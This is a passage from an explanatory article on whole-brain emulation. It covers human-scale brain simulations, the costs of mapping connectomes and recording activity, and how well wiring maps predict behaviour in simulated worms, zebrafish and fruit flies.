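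Other teams have reached the size of a human brain by simulating much simpler neurons. Yamazaki, Igarashi and Yamaura (2021) simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, 578 times slower than real time. In 2024, a Chinese team published the Digital Twin Brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

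Feng and colleagues' simulation, from September 2026, also has 86 billion neurons, but with 100 trillion synapses. The main part of a run took about 50 minutes. Feng and colleagues don't state how many seconds of brain activity that covered, so the simulation's speed can't be compared with that of the others.

The most detailed simulation of an entire cortex models a mouse's, with 9 million multi-compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran in 2025 on 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) presents it as a tool for virtual experiments. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it there, called it a technical milestone that made much larger models seem achievable. The human cortex has about 1,800 times as many neurons as this model, so a human version running at the same speed would need the equivalent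 of about 1,800 Fugaku-sized machines, even if each neuron had no more synapses than in the mouse.

In January 2026, Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reported a German plan to simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex, on the JUPITER supercomputer. The full simulation apparently hasn't run yet, though the article could give the impression that it has. The largest run in the paper behind the plan, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian machine Leonardo. Golosio and colleagues estimated from its memory use that a network nearly 90 times as large would fit on JUPITER.

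Golosio and colleagues also simulated small patches of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex. That network had only 4.1 million neurons but ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs, so size isn't the only thing that slows these simulations.

| Simulation | What it took from real brains | What it filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat cortex | Shapes and electrical behaviour of recorded neurons | Which neurons connect, inferred from nearby branches |
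| K computer, cerebellum | Cell types and general layout | Individual connections, chosen by rules |
| Digital Twin Brain | Wiring density between small regions, from MRI scans | Individual synapses |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | Databases of cell types and of pathways between regions | Connections between individual neurons |
| Leonardo, test for JUPITER | Roughly realistic firing rates and numbers of synapses per neuron | All the wiring, chosen at random |
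| CerebroSim | Grey matter volume and wiring density, from MRI scans | Individual synapses, with random strengths and delays |

None of the human-scale simulations contains the wiring of an actual person's brain at the level of neurons. An MRI scan can show that a thick bundle of fibres connects two regions, but not which of the billions of neurons at each end connect to each other. If someone's memory of a song depends on a pattern of particular synapses, no simulation in the table could have copied it.

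CerebroSim couldn't learn a new song either, because its synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because there is too little evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but can't simulate the brain itself. He is right about the human-scale runs so far. They are good evidence that a large enough computer can handle that many neurons and synapses, which was far from obvious in 2008, but they don't bring researchers much closer to copying a person.

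### Why no copy can match a brain spike for spike

Even if engineers had all the missing data and the right level of detail, the copy's moment-by-moment activity would soon diverge from the original's, because small differences grow.

London and colleagues measured this sensitivity in rats in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010). They recorded from the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be about 800 extra spikes at the next step and 22,000 at the one after. Activity doesn't grow this way because inhibitory neurons respond and prevent other spikes, but every spike they prevent is another difference from what would have happened.

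Measuring a brain more accurately would keep its copy accurate for only slightly longer. Suppose, for illustration, that small differences double every 10 milliseconds. An error of one part in a trillion would then grow as large as the signal after 40 doublings, or 0.4 seconds. A measurement a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only 0.1 seconds.

Perfect measurement wouldn't be enough either, because synapses are unreliable. A spike that reaches a synapse only sometimes releases neurotransmitter, partly because molecules move randomly. A copy could use random numbers to reproduce how often each synapse fails, but its synapses wouldn't fail at the same moments as the original's.

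Digital computers have to round the continuous quantities that brains work with. Rounding makes a copy diverge from the original, but it is a minor source of error. A program that stores a voltage between 0 and 100 millivolts in 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 values about 1.5 microvolts apart. Sandberg and Bostrom put the background electrical noise in recordings from brain tissue at tens of microvolts, at least several times larger than that spacing.

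### Staying within the brain's own variability

Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a copy only has to behave in a way the original might have, given the same kinds of noise. It doesn't have to match the original spike for spike. If researchers could restart one living brain twice from the same state, the two runs would soon differ too, so requiring an exact match is too strict.

London and colleagues' results support this reply. They concluded that so much of the fine timing in the cortex is noise that it must rely mainly on how often neurons fire, or on bursts of input large enough to stand out from the noise. If so, losing track of individual spikes would destroy little information. That can't be true everywhere in the brain, since people locate sounds partly from differences of well under a millisecond in when a sound reaches each ear. A copy would need precise timing in those circuits, but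 it could still allow the ordinary variation they tolerate.

In practice, the brain's own variability is hard to use as a standard for judging a copy. Nobody can return a living brain to an earlier state, so researchers show an animal the same picture many times and measure how much its responses vary. Some of that variation comes from changes in attention, hunger or tiredness, and a good copy should reproduce it from the same causes. If researchers count all the variation as noise, they may accept an inaccurate copy.

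A copy can also be wrong even if each neuron stays within its normal range. Suppose a neuron fires 5 to 9 times in response to a picture. If its copy fires 9 times, that neuron is within range, but if every neuron in the copied brain fires at its maximum at the same time, the overall activity may look more like a seizure than normal vision.

Small consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones, because random errors tend to cancel out. If a copy's learning rule strengthened a synapse by 1 percent too much each day and nothing corrected it, the synapse would be about 38 times too strong after a year. The copy might pass every test in its first week and then gradually become a different person or stop working. Testing a copy would require watching it learn for months or years, as well as comparing its spikes with a recording.

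## What would have to be measured in a human brain

The largest simulations of the human brain had to make up its wiring because nobody has measured it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the field, concludes that a shortage of good experimental data now limits brain models more than hardware or algorithms do.

Copying a person's brain requires data on its structure, its molecules and its activity. Structure means which neurons connect to which, the molecules help determine what each connection does, and activity means when the neurons fire. Researchers can get structural and molecular data from dead tissue, but they can record activity only in a living brain. To collect all three from one person, they would have to record the activity first and cut up the brain after the person died.

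### From a brain to a wiring diagram

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres across, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so researchers map wiring with electron microscopes:

1. They treat the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, and stain it with heavy metals that make cell membranes visible.
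2. They cut the tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick.
3. An electron microscope takes an image of every section.
4. Software lines the images up and traces each neuron from one to the next.
5. People look for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two neurons, and correct them. This step is called *proofreading*.

Tracing has to be extremely reliable. If the sections are 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 of them. Software with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the axon at each section would follow it to the end less than 1 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 1 in a million would raise the success rate to about 95 percent, but many axons are much longer than a millimetre.

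In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the largest piece of human brain yet imaged in enough detail to see synapses. It was about one cubic millimetre of cortex from the side of the head, which surgeons had removed to treat a patient's epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in the images. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to proofread each neuron, and had finished 104 when the map came out. At that speed, proofreading all the neurons would take one person about 28 years of full-time work.

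Zanichelli and colleagues give the sample's share of the brain as 0.00007 percent in their text and 0.000001 percent in a table. The sample is 1.05 cubic millimetres of a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or about 0.00009 percent, so the figure in the text is roughly right. The figure in the table seems to be the share as a fraction, about one millionth, with a percent sign added by mistake.

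### Storage and microscopes for a whole brain

Researchers generally want *voxels*, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, that measure 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. For a whole human brain at the finer resolution:

- **Volume:** 1,200 cubic centimetres = 1.2 × 10^24 cubic nanometres.
- **Voxels:** each takes up 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cubic nanometres, so there are 1.2 × 10^21.
- **Storage:** at 2 bytes per voxel, 2.4 × 10^21 bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes.

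Scaling up the 1.4 petabytes from the human sample gives a similar figure, about 1.6 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for the world's digital storage in 2025. At the earlier, higher figure, one uncompressed brain would fill about 15 percent of that. One compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, within reach of the largest data-centre companies.

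Taking the images is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel for a decade. Each would have to scan about 127 million voxels a second, which is the average speed of the fastest machines when stoppages are included. Advanced microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, so 30,000 would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, and maintaining them could cost as much again every few years.

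X-rays can image much thicker pieces of tissue. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE has reached an imaging speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to scan a human brain in a little over two years. But its target resolution is 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to trace the wiring. Other researchers have made out single synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples.

### The price of a neuron

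In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. For rodents, whose neurons are larger and more branched, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

| Price per neuron | Basis | Total for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm connectome | $1,400 trillion |
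| $1,000 | Proofreading of rodent neurons | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent maps of small animals | $8.6 trillion |
| $0.01 | Schons's target for a billion-dollar human map | $0.86 billion |

The price has fallen from $16,500 to $100, but it would have to fall another 10,000-fold to reach the target. The $100 figure also understates what current methods would cost for a human neuron, which is much harder to trace than a fly's.

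Most of the cost is proofreading. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues put the proofreading at "upwards of $1 billion", or only about $14 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. They report that a difficult mouse neuron takes about 40 hours to proofread, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. Most mouse neurons are simpler, but the Wellcome range still looks more realistic for the methods of the time.

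### What AI tracing has changed

Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, was built to reduce this proofreading. It proposes several ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, and a neural network then scores how closely each result resembles the shape of a real neuron. The network learned from thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it can reject many of the mistakes that proofreaders used to catch.

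On high-quality images, PATHFINDER sped up proofreading 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that rate held across a whole mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, proofreading would take about 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at $10 an hour. A human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or nearly nine million years of full-time work, and cost about $180 billion. AI tracing has made a mouse map look affordable, but a human map would need at least another hundredfold improvement.

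Complete connectomes still exist only for small animals. The latest include one of the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) present in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The largest mouse map, from the MICrONS consortium, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons.

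The next step is ten times larger. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of 11 projects. One of them, led by the Allen Institute, aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years, using two microscopes that each scan with 91 electron beams at once. Covering the whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. A Harvard-led team planned to map another 10 cubic millimetres in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Changes at the NIH seem to have disrupted its funding in early 2025, though the technical work apparently continued.

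Schons now thinks a full mouse connectome could take about five years and cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. He multiplies by a thousand to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome. That assumes proofreading becomes almost fully automated, which many experts he spoke to expect soon.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a perfect connectome wouldn't contain enough information to run a copy of the brain. Electron microscope images show the shapes of neurons and synapses but very little of their receptors or ion channels, and two synapses of the same shape can behave differently if their receptors differ.

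Neuromodulators are even harder to map, because they can drift past the synapse and act on neurons not directly connected to the cell that released them. Glial cells appear in the images, but their shapes don't reveal which chemicals they are releasing. A connectome is also a snapshot, so it can't show how each synapse would change with experience.

*Expansion microscopy* can show some of the missing molecules. Researchers soak the tissue in an absorbent gel, then add water, which makes the gel swell and pull the tissue apart evenly. With a 16-fold expansion, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Researchers can then attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins and see them in colour.

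LICONN, a method published in 2025, expands brain tissue and images it with a light microscope. It traced neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as electron microscopy does. It also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and a protein found at gap junctions, direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopes often miss. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours on one fairly inexpensive microscope, so a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years, roughly three times the estimate for electron microscopes. The expanded brain would fill about 5 cubic metres. Faster light microscopes exist, but nobody has yet combined their speed with this resolution over a large volume.

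Nobody knows how many proteins researchers would have to measure to copy a brain. They have labelled more than 20 in a single piece of mouse brain by repeatedly staining and washing it. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of different molecular labels, and each extra round of staining takes time and can distort the tissue.

*Protein barcoding* labels neurons to make them easier to trace. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins into a mouse's brain, and each neuron makes a random selection of them. In theory, 18 proteins, each present or absent, give 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. If a section is damaged, software can still match the two ends of a broken axon by their barcode. In a test on mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

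Even with 25 proteins, about 2,600 neurons in a human brain would share each barcode. That may not matter much, because neurons with the same barcode would usually be far apart. The larger problem is that only living neurons can make the proteins. Someone who wanted a barcoded copy of their brain would need viruses injected throughout it before they died, and one of the better viruses for reaching the brain through the blood enters only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Barcoding is therefore much more promising for mice than for people.

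### Why nobody can record every neuron

Cost is the main obstacle to mapping structure. Preserved tissue lasts for years, so researchers can divide it among as many microscopes as they can afford. Labelling more molecules also depends largely on money and better chemistry. To record activity, however, researchers have to measure neurons while they are firing, inside a brain that they mustn't damage.

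The most productive method for recording many neurons uses light. Researchers genetically alter an animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. But brain tissue scatters light, so ordinary fluorescence microscopes can image only 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres into it. Microscopes that use infrared light, which scatters less, reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres, and the best reach about 1.3 millimetres. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Brighter lasers help only up to a point, because they heat the tissue and damage the cells.

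The largest recording of individual neurons covered about one million in a mouse's cortex, or 1.4 percent of its brain, but measured them only twice a second, far too slowly to show when each spike occurred. Proteins that respond directly to voltage can be fast enough, but a recent recording that used them covered only about 300 spiking neurons in mouse cortex for 20 minutes.

Doctors can't routinely alter the genes in a person's neurons, so recordings of single human neurons rely on electrodes. In one study, surgeons inserted thin silicon probes into the brains of eight patients during operations. Each recording lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and the probes recorded 596 neurons in total, with at most about 100 per probe at once. At 100 neurons per probe, recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 860 million probes. Each probe pushes tissue aside and can cause inflammation, so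 inserting that many would destroy the brain.

Measuring a human brain's 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 8.6 million times the record in mice. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, reaching 17.2 trillion measurements a second would take about a century, and physical limits would probably stop the trend well before then.

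Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain will likely stay permanently out of reach. One possible way around the limits is "neural dust", tiny implants that use ultrasound for power and to transmit their readings. Researchers have tested it in the nerves and muscles of rodents. But if each implant were a cube 50 micrometres wide, one per neuron would take up almost 11 litres, about nine times the volume of the brain. If each could record 100 neurons, the implants would still take up 9 percent of the brain's volume. "Permanently" may be too strong, since no law of nature rules out a much smaller device, but nobody has a credible design for one.

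### Inferring activity from structure

Copying a brain may not require recording every neuron. Modellers use recordings to set the numbers in a model, such as how strongly each synapse acts, and to check the model's predictions. If they could work out those numbers from a neuron's shape, connections and proteins, they could get most of what they need from a dead brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to do this in animals small enough to measure completely. A team would record an animal's neurons, map the same animal's wiring and molecules, and train a model to predict the activity from the map. If the model also worked on animals it wasn't trained on, researchers could try it on larger brains.

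MICrONS has already collected paired data of this kind. Before imaging its cubic millimetre of cortex, the team recorded about 75,000 neurons over six days while the mouse was awake. But the map lacks most of the molecular detail, and recordings alone often can't show how a circuit works. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can test this in mice by using light to switch on one neuron and watching the other, but they can't do this in a living person.

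Rules learned from mice may also fail in people. In one comparison, neurons in macaque cortex received between a fifth and a half as many synaptic inputs as those in mice. Researchers can partially check the rules using tissue removed during brain surgery, by keeping slices alive, injecting current into single human neurons and recording the responses. They could then map the same slices, though a slice has lost most of its normal inputs.

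Whether a human brain can be copied despite the limits on recording therefore depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour is determined by its structure and molecules. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and thinks a series of studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it needs. If a small animal is successfully emulated first, he guesses that a human emulation could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it wouldn't be a copy of anyone in particular.

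### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Stanford University is trying to model the human brain using scans that don't require opening the skull. The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount.

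The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes how a team will combine two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine locates activity to within about a millimetre by measuring oxygen in the blood. Magnetoencephalography detects the brain's magnetic fields through wearable sensors and can follow changes from one millisecond to the next, but locates them less precisely. In the first experiments, participants watch and listen to everyday scenes and describe them, first in one scanner and then in the other. The team will train an AI model to predict the scans and the participants' behaviour.

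Both scanners average over many neurons. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 72,000 neurons on average, and the blood supply would respond in much the same way no matter which tenth of them fired. The MRI signal also takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, long enough for someone to hear more than 20 words.

The institute hypothesizes that a model required to match both scanners' data and people's behaviour will capture finer detail than either scanner can, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". This could work for patterns that most brains share, since the two scans together rule out many possibilities that each allows alone. It is much less likely to work for details that differ between people. If two people's brains store the same memory in different synapses but produce the same averages and behaviour, no amount of this data could distinguish them.

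The model would be a simulation of a brain, not an emulation, but it could still be very useful for predicting how a patient will respond to a treatment, one of the project's long-term aims.

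## What simulated worms, fish and flies have shown

Nobody can yet map a whole human brain, but researchers have mapped the nervous systems of some small animals and can record much of their activity. By comparing the maps with the recordings, they can test how well wiring predicts an animal's neural activity and behavior.

### Forty years with a map of the worm

Hermaphrodites of the roundworm *C. elegans* have 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram, pieced together from several individuals. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals, but nobody has built an emulation that matches a living worm's activity and full range of behaviour.

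Part of the reason is that modellers lack electrical measurements for most of the worm's neurons, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, had to infer the properties of many ion channels from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but at the time of their report its neurons drove the body and received no sensory feedback.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested the wiring map directly by switching on one neuron at a time and watching which others responded. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, passed their strict test for a reliable response.

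They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring map and scored the predictions with a standard measure:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based model scored below 0. Adjusting the strength and sign of every known connection to match the measurements improved the fit, but it was still poor.

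Neurons that the map showed as directly connected were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift through the surrounding fluid. A neuron called RID has only a few weak synapses onto other neurons, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring-based model predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared.

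The engineered worms were sluggish, and Randi and colleagues held them still, so signals in a healthy, moving worm may differ. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong, though the RID result doesn't depend on the simulation. Drifting neuropeptides may matter less in a human brain, where they would have much further to travel.

The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, including 14 kinds of ion channel, along with a body that has 96 muscles. The simulated worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag, and each movement changes what it senses next.

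Zhao and colleagues used an optimisation program that adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The correlations between pairs of neurons had a mean squared error of 0.076, so they were typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the program tuned the model to produce realistic activity, this figure reflects how well the model fits known data more than how well it would predict new data. The model also reproduces only one behaviour, while real worms sleep, search for food and learn to avoid harmful smells.

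### Forecasting the activity of a fish's brain

A week-old zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so a microscope can record nearly its whole brain at once. *ZAPBench* (2025) is a public test based on one such recording. The recording covers more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish, measured roughly once a second for about two hours while the fish watched moving patterns, flashes and other images. A program receives a stretch of this activity and must forecast what comes next.

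The recording has nine parts, each with different images, and one part can't be used for training. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best-known attempt so far trained a neural network on the raw video instead of on a separate trace for each neuron. The network beat the trace-based methods when given only a little past activity, but did about as well as they did when given more. On the part it hadn't trained on, its forecasts were better one step ahead than further into the future. Training it first on data from two other fish didn't help.

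Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasting is still a challenge. More data should help, but the amounts needed are very large. They describe a similar project that trained on recordings from 284 worms, and its forecasts held up for about 20 time steps. They estimate that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take roughly 8,400 worms.

None of these forecasts used a wiring map, so they are a baseline for models that do. The ZAPBench team is now mapping the wiring of the same fish, which would be the first vertebrate to have both its whole-brain activity recorded and its wiring mapped. If adding the map clearly improves the forecasts, that will be good evidence that the wiring helps explain the activity.

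A smaller study has already found that wiring can predict activity in fish. In 2024, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of the brainstem that helps control the eyes. They built a very simple model from the number of synapses between neurons, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

Behaviour is easier to reproduce than brain activity. Also in 2024, Liu and colleagues built a simulated zebrafish without a wiring map, then put its control system into a robot that held its position in flowing water by sight alone. Fish-like swimming is therefore weak evidence that a machine works like a fish's brain.

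### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best results from wiring alone come from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain as identical point neurons. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited its targets. They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which they set to 0.275 millivolts. At that setting, a resting neuron needs simultaneous signals from about 160 excitatory synapses to fire.

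When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons reliably activated MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 was activated in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring.

They then tested the model on living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved:

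| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. That figure overstates the model's skill, because only 14 types moved the proboscis at all, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for the other 92, or 87 percent. The model's predictions of movement are more impressive, since 10 of 11 were correct.

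Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent agreed with experiments. Without the 106 types in the table, the figure was 84 percent. One success came from a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae. The model predicted that a group of touch-sensitive neurons would barely activate a neuron that triggers cleaning, despite having 78 synapses onto it, apparently because other neurons intervene. Recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction.

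The model's failures suggest what it is missing. Every neuron in it is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibition often has nothing to suppress. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, possibly by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but doesn't do so in the model. The model also fails for a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, the same kind of signal that the worm's wiring map leaves out.

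Most of these predictions are about which neurons affect which in two fairly simple circuits. Shiu and colleagues didn't expect the firing rates to be accurate. But their results are much better than those from the worm, and suggest that wiring can be enough to work out the rough logic of some circuits.

### Eon's fly and the maps that followed

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes the work as a combination of existing models.

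The brain is the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. The program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, such as two that are involved in steering.
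4. Separate controllers turn those commands into movements, which change what the fly senses.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model sets roughly where the fly goes but not how its legs move. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of its brain. The simulation uses only a few of them, and the company chose by hand how strongly they affect the body. The company calls the simulated fly's vision "decorative" because what the fly sees has little effect on what it does. The simulated fly also has no hunger and can't learn.

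Eon says in its account that the fly doesn't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's behaviour. In *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say the model isn't a full copy of a fly. Calling it "uploaded" was therefore very misleading.

The brain map that Eon used lacks the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which is one reason the company needed separate controllers for the legs. Newer maps include it. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes a map of a female fly's brain and cord, with about 160,000 neurons. Correcting the map took 155 proofreaders about 39 person-years. Even so, only 18 percent of its synapses have identified neurons on both sides. The paper also estimates how strongly each neuron influences every other, but describes these estimates as no substitute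 for experiments.

The release of a similar map of a male fly led to a craze for online videos of "fly brains" playing the shooting game Doom, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency (Mineault, 2026). For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault looked at the source code where he could find it. The simulated fly that played Beat Saber, a virtual-reality rhythm game, had been trained on a single song and couldn't play others, because it hardly used its visual input. Mineault writes that the connectome is "beside the point" in other projects that trained a flexible program on top of the wiring.

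### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington deliberately demonstrated this problem in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and got the fly to walk.

The fly's body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how these are changing. Brunton and colleagues mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, including those that a real worm uses for smell. The signals spread through all 302 neurons along the worm's real connections, whose strengths stayed fixed. A separate artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. Only this network was trained, using reinforcement learning with rewards for matching the leg movements of real flies.

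The result walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between the legs. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Since the simulated brain was a worm's, the walking can't be evidence that it works like a fly's.

Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, since all the learning took place outside it. They didn't test this, and one of the paper's three reviewers for the journal *eLife* asked them to, by shuffling or replacing the worm's wiring. The same reviewer pointed out that imitating a short stretch of walking may be easy, and that the warning applies to any model with many adjustable numbers, however it was trained.

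The other two reviewers suggested that the worm's wiring might have contributed something. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, and walking is rhythmic too, so the trained network may have converted a real rhythm from the worm's neurons into steps. If so, the worm's brain might do much worse at a task such as navigating by sight. One reviewer also asked how Brunton and colleagues could have recognised a meaningless model if they hadn't built it to be meaningless.

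### Real wiring against scrambled wiring

One way to answer that question is to scramble the wiring and see whether the model gets worse. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* with FlyGM, a controller whose connections follow the fly's brain. They trained it to walk and turn, first by having it imitate an existing controller and then by reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to a scrambled version in which each neuron kept its number of connections but not its partners, a completely random network, and an ordinary artificial neural network.

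The table gives the average error, in degrees, in the direction the simulated fly faced. In all three versions based on a network of neurons, every connection has the same strength.

| Task | Fly's wiring | Scrambled | Random | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 2 cm/s | 4.9 | 7.8 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| Straight, 3 cm/s | 5.9 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 7.2 |
| Gentle turn, 3 cm/s | 6.9 | 9.7 | 17.5 | 8.9 |
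| Sharp turn, 3 cm/s | 11.0 | 13.6 | 125.4 | 13.9 |

The fly's wiring did best on every task, with errors 19 to 37 percent smaller than those of the scrambled version. Jin and colleagues emphasise a larger gap on the sharp turn, where the error was 8.3 degrees for FlyGM and 13.6 for the scrambled network, but in that comparison only FlyGM had realistic connection strengths.

The real wiring therefore helps a network learn to control a fly's body, which the sphinx experiment couldn't show. But the scrambled version also learned to walk, so a model's ability to walk doesn't show that its wiring is right. Scrambling also destroys general features of the brain, such as its left-right symmetry, and some of the real wiring's advantage may come from those features rather than from the exact connections. FlyGM also isn't an emulation, because training set the properties of its neurons to make the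 body move well, not to match those of a real fly's neurons.

### Many settings can give the same activity

A wiring map leaves out values such as how excitable each neuron is. These values are hard to infer from recordings because very different values can produce the same activity. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* calls this *parametric degeneracy*.

Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, and B's response equals the strength of the synapse multiplied by B's excitability. A strength of 2 and an excitability of 6 give a response of 12, but so do a strength of 4 and an excitability of 3. A recording of B's response to A can't distinguish the two. But if a drug lowered B's excitability by 2, the first response would drop to 8 and the second to 4.

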